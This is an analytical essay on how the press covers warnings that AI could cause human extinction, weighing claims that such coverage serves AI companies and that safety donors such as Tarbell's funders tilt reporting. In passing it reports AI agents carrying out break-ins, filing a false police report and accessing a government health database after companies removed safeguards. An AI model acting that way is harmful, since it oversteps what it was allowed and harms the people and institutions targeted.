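Roose trusts people at the labs partly because they see more advanced systems than the public does. Ball (2026) takes the opposite view in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. According to the article's summary line, most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, and working in it makes people less reliable commentators. Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%, which "seems plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which had been public for weeks. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything else.

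Roose had anticipated part of this, writing that executives may exaggerate because they stand to profit, but that independent experts were saying similar things. He named Hinton, Buchanan and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive. In an interview for *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Bengio described some researchers' hopes for AI as "playing dice with humanity's future" and said he wanted the law to ban systems that are designed to pursue their own interests and able to overpower people.

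That rebuts the suspicion about money, but not Ball's better point that being good at building neural networks doesn't make someone good at predicting what will happen to humanity. He notes that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that drug developers are just as unimpressed when Demis Hassabis predicts an end to all disease in a decade or so. A reporter who prints a figure like Hubinger's should therefore ask how he reached it.

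The objection is not a reason for less coverage, though. Ball himself was dismayed by how few questions journalists asked. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Hashim, much like Ball, wants reporters who know enough to ask follow-up questions, and Tarbell's fellowships put new reporters in touch with experts for that reason.

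### Frightened readers with nothing to do

A friend who covers arts and culture for a local news outlet asked Emily Forlini, Fortune's senior AI reporter, what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini thought it was the question everyone should be asking. She argued that warnings like Coxon's are more likely to create anxiety than change. The columnist Matt Yglesias nearly concedes the point. He takes the risk seriously and says the people working on it are not cranks, but he argues in an excerpt in *Matt Yglesias on AI Policy* that a typical person's efforts to reduce it soon stop achieving much.

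Newport's complaint in *Dear AI Companies* is harsher. He calls the industry's warnings "doom trolling" and says that issuing them is a choice, not a sombre duty. But he is criticising the companies, not the press. If reporters didn't report the warnings, readers couldn't judge that choice.

Readers can do little on their own about a pandemic or a banking crisis either, but newspapers still report them because people can also act through votes, unions and campaigns. Forlini noted that after Coxon's thread, people on social media were urging others to call their legislators. The technology writer Brian Merchant is certain that AI will not exterminate anyone, but thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against the big technology companies. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) described a week of questions from people who do not usually talk much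 about AI. That is some evidence of new interest, but not yet evidence that it will last or lead to anything.

Forlini's objection is therefore right about stories that report only the fear, but it is not a reason to publish fewer warnings. She did not intend it as one, and wrote that the public needs to hear from credible people inside the companies and that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak. Several AI bills were already in Congress before Coxon resigned, and a reporter could have named one and said who was blocking it. Regulators could also act on the proof Forlini found missing from Coxon's thread, such as internal emails. Reporters would have to find that proof, because readers cannot get it and public warnings rarely include it.

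## The view that extinction stories serve AI companies and hide present harms

Some critics think that reporters who cover extinction help AI companies. Bode argues that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do, secure laws that protect them, distance executives from their own bad choices and distract the public from more realistic horrors. He thinks news organisations gain too, since they can chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

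These arguments usually combine three claims. The marketing claim is that fear of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts money and invites rules that shut out competitors. The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The ideology claim is that the people building AI hold a quasi-religious belief, which reporters repeat as expertise. Each could be true without the other two. The marketing and ideology claims are also in tension, because people who sincerely expect the end of the world aren't inventing the danger to raise money.

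### Fear as a sales pitch

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Ioan Marc Jones calls this "criti-hype" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Critics were already making the argument in 2023, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* included the line "The paranoia is the marketing" and the science magazine Undark published an essay that called doomsaying "great marketing".

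The other half of the claim is about regulation. In 2023 Altman suggested that the US government license those it trusted to train AI models. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* reported the reply from Emad Mostaque, who ran a smaller company, Stability AI, that licences "are a kinda moat". He meant that they would protect established companies from competitors like his. The Nation pointed out that Altman was also threatening to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if the EU went ahead with its own rules.

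Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies' warnings were "a ploy for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru wants courts to hold the companies liable under existing laws. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, similarly thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. That worry would be fair even if the risk of extinction were high.

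Conservatives have their own version of this view. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* complained that television programmes had presented Coxon as a Good Samaritan when he was asking for government regulation.

### What extinction stories leave out

In June 2023 the scientific journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It argued that such talk suits the technology companies' agenda and gets in the way of regulating the harm AI already does. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," the editors concluded. The editorial combines the distraction argument with part of the marketing argument.

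In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender asked researchers and policymakers to focus on stopping people from using AI to hurt others. Hanna studies the workers who prepare data for AI systems, and how that data worsens racial, gender and class inequalities. The ethicists described in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blamed reporters as well as technology leaders, because reporters invite predictions of disaster.

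The essay in Undark made the less familiar argument that a company wanting to look responsible would prefer to address extinction, because undoing the damage AI was causing to jobs, equality and the environment would be far more expensive. Its author expected action against extinction to amount to vague papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it looks much weaker now, because Sanders's bill would forbid the companies to build what several of them describe as their main goal.

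Altman, Amodei and Musk had all just called for a slowdown when Lennard (2026) published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* in September. She thought it a waste of time to speculate about whether they meant it, since talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for them either way. She also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

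Her argument is better than Bode's in one respect, since it doesn't depend on guessing an executive's motives. But the timing is weak evidence, because public opposition had been growing for months and almost any warning in 2026 would have coincided with it. This one also came in the same week as Coxon's resignation. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, suggested that the industry was also covering up financial weakness. That doesn't fit Anthropic well, since the company took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

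In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) responded to the editorial by arguing that people can worry about two things at once, and that present harms can make later threats harder to handle. Connelly directs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Price used to be its academic director. The first claim would need experiments to test whether readers' attention works that way. Their more serious objection was that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They used commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough limit on the risk people might accept from AI, and argued that Nature's editors could not possibly know that the risk was that low.

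Price and Connelly say that institutions should filter out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on credibility. This is a good reply to the charge of "fearmongering", but a weaker one to the complaint about the companies' agenda, because such attacks do bear on credibility when the person giving the warning also sells the product.

### Prophets and believers

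Newport accepts that the companies' leaders mean what they say, which is why he is so angry with them. He guesses that they are following an ideology of "technological salvation", a term he borrows from Adam Becker, who wrote *More Everything Forever*. He says Altman, Amodei and many of their employees see themselves as prophets of a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it.

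Farrell (2025) writes in a review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, that Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include "perfect health, immortality". In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot compares warnings about AI with prophecies of the end times, which begin with a corrupt world and a warning, then move through a period of trials to a point where humanity's survival is at stake.

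The resemblance is real, but many people describe climate change in the same order, and climate scientists are still right. The ideology claim is stronger when it is about whether a reporter's sources reached their views independently. If a dozen insiders learned to fear superintelligence from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a dozen separate conclusions would be. An article that lists several executives' estimates may therefore look better supported than it is. Hinton's and Bengio's views are harder to explain this way, since both men were eminent long before they began warning the public in 2023.

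Newport's doubts are also technical. He explains that the systems behind the summer's hacks are ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out. They became dangerous because companies gave them hacking tools, removed safeguards and let them run unsupervised for days. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects them to do a great deal of harm. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on them with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", and that the companies are therefore "acting outside market interest".

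In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic has told investors that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Executives may believe in salvation, but they also have a commercial reason to do what Newport describes.

In the French journalist Thibault Prévost's account, extinction stories combine belief and salesmanship. *Les prophètes de l'IA* (Prévost, 2024) describes start-ups selling investors the imminent end of the world, and his publisher's catalogue, Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights*, describes technology oligarchs "playing messiah" to keep control of their tool. After Coxon's resignation, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, called the coverage a failure of journalism and said the panic had delighted the industry. Newport portrays his prophets as sincere, but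 someone playing messiah may not be. Ball takes a position between the two. He calls extinction a story the industry has imposed on everyone else, but doesn't accuse the people who tell it of lying.

If Bode is right, editors should give the warnings much less space. But if Newport is right, they should run a front-page story when a company's senior staff say their product may kill everyone. Newport also suggests that Congress should act.

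### Whether danger has sold AI

The best early example for the marketing claim is from 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. The decision drew far more attention to the model than it would otherwise have received, and the company released the full version later that year anyway. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the episode using a traders' saying about being right too early.

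Anthropic's Mythos, the model that Garrison Lovely called a superhuman hacker, prompted similar suspicions. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram explained that sceptics think companies will want to buy a model that sounds dangerous, and governments will let its makers help to regulate it. He compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but one who "is also trying to sell shares".

Both cases show that danger attracts publicity, but they don't show that the threat of extinction does, because the stated worries were misuse and hacking. Warning people about Mythos also advertised it, since a model that can break into software can help its owner find flaws before attackers do. Few customers would pay more for a system because its makers couldn't control it. Investors might, if they took loss of control as a sign of enormous ability, and Seymour defends this version of the claim.

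The evidence for the regulatory half of the claim is mixed. Altman did propose licences. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large and expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. Companies hoping to use fear to burden smaller competitors should have welcomed such a law. Their opposition fits the simpler explanation that they wanted to look responsible without being bound. Bode expects protectionist AI laws in 2027, so readers can soon check that part of his argument.

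If fear of extinction were a good way to sell AI, more companies would use it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and has made more money from the boom than almost anyone, has compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman's record also fits the theory poorly. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, when OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, he published an optimistic essay that did not mention extinction. He was warning people again in 2026, which is hard to explain if he had used the fear while he needed it and then dropped it.

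### What the warnings have cost

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's reply to Coxon as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation to investors.

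The prospectus became public on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before selling shares. Mowshowitz, who considers extinction likely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot". He found only brief mentions of existential risk and an effort to sound like a normal company.

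The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Its brevity is more informative, since Anthropic had every reason to make its best case to investors and, if Mowshowitz is right, chose to say little about existential risk.

The disadvantages for AI companies are easier to see outside the stock market. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, which Newport called a good start. Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence. On 20 October protesters held "Nationwide Walkouts to Freeze AI", and a photograph with Higdon's article shows some of them at a city council meeting in Memphis.

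Four advocacy groups have also used AI companies' warnings against them in court. On 12 November they asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the groups cited the companies' own statements that AI might one day destroy humanity. They argued that other industries are not allowed to treat making dangerous goods as inevitable, least of all goods "that could kill us all". A company that has publicly described a danger will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

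Leaders' statements are only part of the case, however. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in and other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to an Australian government healthcare database. Another plaintiff is a consumer group, and the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) stressed bioweapons and cyberattacks. The groups might have sued even if every executive had stayed silent. Their use of an existing state law against unfair business practices is also close to what Gebru recommends.

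Some employees have been willing to lose money. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back vested shares. Kokotajlo can hardly have been trying to raise the value of shares he was prepared to lose, though this does not clear OpenAI of that motive.

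The backlash shows that talk of extinction has become poor advertising, at least with the public. Companies may still have meant it as advertising, since they often misjudge campaigns. There is also little sign yet that customers have left. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, although Coxon resigned only three weeks before the quarter ended.

### How a warning can be both sincere and useful

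When executives signed the extinction statement in 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. None did, so they presumably did not believe it. As a test of belief, this is too strict for people who place the danger a few years away, or who think a less careful rival would take over if they stopped. But the second excuse is convenient, because it lets a company keep doing what makes it money.

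A company's requests to governments may be just as ambiguous. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to do so together. A frightened company would ask for that, because its rivals would carry on if it paused alone. A market leader might ask for it too, because a joint slowdown could preserve its lead. A better sign of sincerity would be a sacrifice that rivals don't share, or support for a binding rule that hurts the company more than its competitors. Anthropic has made one such sacrifice, in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would not agree to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, and Trump directed federal agencies to stop using them. This shows that the company will sometimes put a principle ahead of a large customer, but it is little evidence that it fears extinction.

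Sincerity and self-interest can also reinforce each other. People who expected AI to transform the world were more likely to found AI companies, and to attract investors and employees who agreed with them. The belief could spread through the industry because it was useful, without anyone lying. In 2023 The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* compared the companies to a burglar complaining about the locks on your house, but still called the danger "very real indeed". The companies may know a good deal about the danger, so their warnings are worth checking even for people who dislike them.

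Private records would be the best evidence of whether executives believe their own warnings. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The marketing claim will be harder to defend if emails and board papers confirm his account of executives' private fears. But Bode will have been largely right about executives if the records show that they talk about doom in interviews and dismiss it among themselves. Lawyers for the groups that sued in November could ask for such documents if the judge lets the case go ahead.

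## The view that safety advocates' money tilts the coverage

Accelerationists, who favour faster AI development with few legal limits, also think money distorts the coverage, but they blame donors who fear extinction. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is turning consumers against AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

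Donors concerned about AI safety could influence coverage without dictating stories. They could pay to train reporters who already think AI is the most important subject, then offer them free to editors who can't afford to hire. The editors would still control every article, but they would have an extra person pitching AI stories full time. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on an AI reporter whose salary an outside nonprofit paid.

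The nonprofit was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Hashim worked. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, concedes that nobody can produce a memo in which Tarbell tells reporters what to write, but argues that nobody has to edit a reporter's copy "when you get to choose which reporters are funded to file". That is true in principle, but whether the funding has changed the coverage depends on which reporters Tarbell chooses and what newsrooms would have published without them.

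### Fellows in Congress

Journalists had already found donors with the same concerns paying for staff in Congress. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had in effect created Horizon the year before.

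Three senators were leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies working on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network's focus on extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would entrench the biggest companies.

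A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds congressional fellows. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. His answer is less reassuring because Open Philanthropy, in a document last updated in August 2022, said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said applicants did not need any particular worldview.

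Good Ventures, another of the couple's nonprofits, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Such payments are much easier to document than whether a fellow changed a bill. Blumenthal's office said that he made his own decisions.

### The charge of panic

Sociologists call public alarm a moral panic when it is far out of proportion to the threat. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, thinks the term fits AI coverage since 2023. On her blog that April, Weiss-Blatt (2023) promoted one of her articles with the line "Instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic".

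She sets out the argument more fully in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. In her account, reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without explaining that they came from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism. Rationalism grew up around online forums and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and aims to improve how people reason. She says that three rich men, Moskovitz, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, made hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI possible, but that news stories rarely mentioned them. She also complains that reporters don't mention that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

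Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She doesn't ask them to denounce every warning. This is good advice, and reporters should apply it equally to people who dismiss the danger, some of whom have invested in AI companies.

To call the alarm a panic, however, she has to show that it is excessive. She describes one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI told to make diamonds kills everyone for their atoms, and says that such scenarios are "riddled with holes". She then writes that "the validity of the claims hardly matters", because the movements are keeping up a shared story. But her argument depends on whether the claims are valid, since alarm about a real danger of that size would not be a panic.

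Some of her evidence also suggests that frightening coverage of AI would have appeared without donors' money. A Guardian writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as his article on best cases. Microsoft's chief technology officer described Kevin Roose's unsettling conversation with the Bing chatbot as "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". If frightening stories are that popular, editors have a reason to run them whoever pays for AI safety research.

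In *2023*, a Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt wrote that the idea of extinction risk, backed by effective altruists, "took over" coverage of AI that year. Fellowships cannot explain much of that, because Tarbell had only seven fellows even in 2024. Donors probably had more effect on 2023's headlines by funding the campaigns that reporters covered. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million late in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which later organised the extinction statement. The money helped bring the statement to reporters' attention, but it doesn't explain why Hinton signed it.

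Weiss-Blatt has also accused film-makers of false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence favours one. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she objected that a documentary had put Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of a Harry Potter fan fiction. Hashim made nearly the opposite complaint when he compared AI coverage with early reporting on climate change. Both accusations assume that the evidence has settled the question, but the experts disagree about it.

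### What Tarbell pays for

Tarbell began in 2022. Its fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, sometimes with an extra year. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000 for the next group, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Salaries were much lower in January, when Roush (2026), in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, reported $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

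Time has had four Tarbell fellows. Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times, The Information, MIT Technology Review, CBS News and the South China Morning Post have also taken fellows. The Tarbell Center now lists NPR, Fortune, Scientific American, USA Today and CNBC among its partners. Some of these outlets covered the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation prominently, but a partnership doesn't show that a fellow wrote any particular story or that the outlet favours one side. Fortune also published Forlini's complaint that Coxon had offered no proof.

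Tarbell also funds individual articles and publishes Hashim's newsletter, Transformer. The Society of Environmental Journalists' 2026 call for proposals, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, listed grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for subjects including AI companies, politics and military uses. The Dossier calculated an average of more than $7,600 an article. It also reported that a panel judges the applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, so the staff can influence which stories get money, even if they never see a draft.

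Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations to Tarbell since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient Giving, 8% from Tallinn and about 1% from the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies that Tarbell's reporters cover. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns on his stake would go to philanthropy, so he would not profit personally, but his foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

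The best evidence for the selection argument is a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* told readers that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which many editors would consider a campaigner's job. Tarbell also recruits through the journalism trade press, and it says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner. It could follow that rule and still choose many people who worry about extinction, if enough of them applied.

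### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that had criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI objected to the story's funding but not to the reporting itself. It told NBC privately that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

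OpenAI was right to want a disclosure. The Institute provides a tiny share of Tarbell's funding, but readers should know when someone in a story has helped to pay its writer, and NBC should have told them from the start. The connection does not make the story wrong, though. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about its complaint.

Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said it never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and accused OpenAI of "attempting to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the factual findings". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said the foundation had no part in coverage decisions either. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent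 company, who would not discuss the arrangements on the record, said fellows answered to the newsroom's own editors.

Tani disclosed that his employer, Semafor, had taken a fellow that year but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He gave no reason, so the episode isn't evidence for or against the programme. He thought fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he advised editors to think twice about taking journalists from an outside organisation with a point of view when trust in the media was at a record low. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

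### The $10 million fund

Tarbell did not become more cautious after the complaint. In October, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would make grants directly to newsrooms and other AI reporting projects, spending the $10 million by the end of 2027. The first $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who used to present the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. Another $250,000 will help an NPR desk cover AI's connections with politics, money and power.

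*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted article that Abu-Fadel edited, reports that most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though Tarbell may give some projects millions. Crosson said that firewalls separate donors from Tarbell's work and Tarbell from the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through the newsletter Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered.

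These rules protect a story once a reporter is working on it, but they do not stop Tarbell's staff from preferring applicants who share their concerns. Roose argued in March 2025, before the NPR grant, that people should take AGI seriously, so the grant cannot have bought that opinion. But it gives a larger platform to someone who already held it, which is what the accelerationists object to.

The fund's priorities include how AI companies and allied political groups influence regulation. That is a good subject, but safety donors also influence regulation, as Politico showed. Tarbell would have a strong answer to its critics if it paid for an equally tough investigation of Coefficient Giving.

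### Paid videos

Some safety groups pay for coverage more directly, by sponsoring people who make online videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

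The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires experienced creators to devote 60% of their content during that time to AI's effects on society. They can make videos about jobs instead of extinction, but the funder still sets the topic. Tarbell says it never sets topics for the work it funds. Sponsorship does not always change a presenter's mind. Hank Green, whose channel ran the ControlAI episode, said that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

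The AI industry also spends money to influence this debate. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back political groups, known as super PACs, that describe safety advocates as "doomers" who obstruct American progress and want rules favourable to Anthropic.

### What AI companies pay for

AI companies also give news organisations a great deal of money, though most of it does not pay for stories about AI. By January 2025 OpenAI had arrangements with 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab. In a typical licensing deal, the company pays a publisher for the use of its articles. OpenAI also agreed that month to fund four Axios newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, called the sum "significant" without disclosing it and said "nothing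 we do depends on OpenAI".

The Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism, runs a programme that pays newspapers to hire AI engineers. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* described uses such as searching the Philadelphia Inquirer's archive and helping the Seattle Times to sell advertising. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reported that OpenAI added another $10 million on its own in September 2026. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, who took part while working at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he never felt he had to abandon ProPublica's careful approach to AI.

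In July 2026 OpenAI renewed its support for the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reported that recipients had used the first round of funding for tasks such as fundraising, translation and data analysis. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI (2026) announced free ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and staff at two journalism schools, Newmark at the City University of New York and Medill at Northwestern University.

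| Payer | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Editorial conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell | Fellows in newsrooms | $75,000–$135,000 each | Reporting on AI | Newsroom's own editors direct the work | Tarbell Center, Tani |
| Tarbell | NPR | $730,000 in two grants | A podcast, and reporting on AI and power | Tarbell promises a firewall and asks for disclosure | Abu-Fadel |
| Frame Fellowship | About a dozen video creators | Not reported | Support for eight weeks | 60% of content must be about AI's effects on society | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
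| OpenAI, with Microsoft at first | Lenfest Institute | $20 million in two rounds, half in product credits | AI engineers and tools for newsrooms | No licensing terms in the first round | Axios, Abu-Fadel |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $18 million in two rounds, including $8 million in credits | AI tools for nonprofit newsrooms | Not reported | Axios |
| OpenAI | Axios | Undisclosed | Four local newsrooms for three years | Axios says it has editorial independence | Nieman Lab, Axios |
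| OpenAI | Two journalism schools | More than 400 subscriptions | Learning to use AI | Not reported | OpenAI |

The two local news programmes total $38 million, but $18 million of that is credit for the companies' own products. The remaining $20 million is less than the $26 million Tarbell has received. Tarbell's money is also more directly connected to the coverage, because it pays people to write about AI, while an engineer who improves a newspaper's archive has no say in what the paper reports about OpenAI.

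Company money could still affect coverage if publishers feared losing it. Axios ran one of the starkest headlines about Coxon's resignation, but Anthropic is OpenAI's rival, so Axios's coverage of OpenAI would be a better test. Semafor, which published Tani's articles, has taken money from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, for a news feed called Signals. PYMNTS reported that a person familiar with the deal said the amount was "substantial" to Semafor's business.

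Owners can influence coverage more directly than sponsors can. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reporting that the Washington Post published unsigned editorials in favour of expanding data centres. The newspaper often failed to make clear that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder in Amazon, which operates many of them.

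### How to test for a tilt

A fair test of the accelerationists' claim would compare fellows' stories with those that colleagues at the same outlets wrote about the same events. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good choice, because almost every newsroom covered it. Researchers who did not know which stories came from fellows could record whom each story quoted, whether it mentioned extinction and how much space it gave the company's reply.

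If the fellows' stories differed, Tarbell might have influenced the fellows, or it might have hired people who would have written that way anyway. Researchers could tell which happened by comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. They should also count AI stories at each outlet before and after a fellow arrived, because a newsroom can become preoccupied with AI even if every article is fair.

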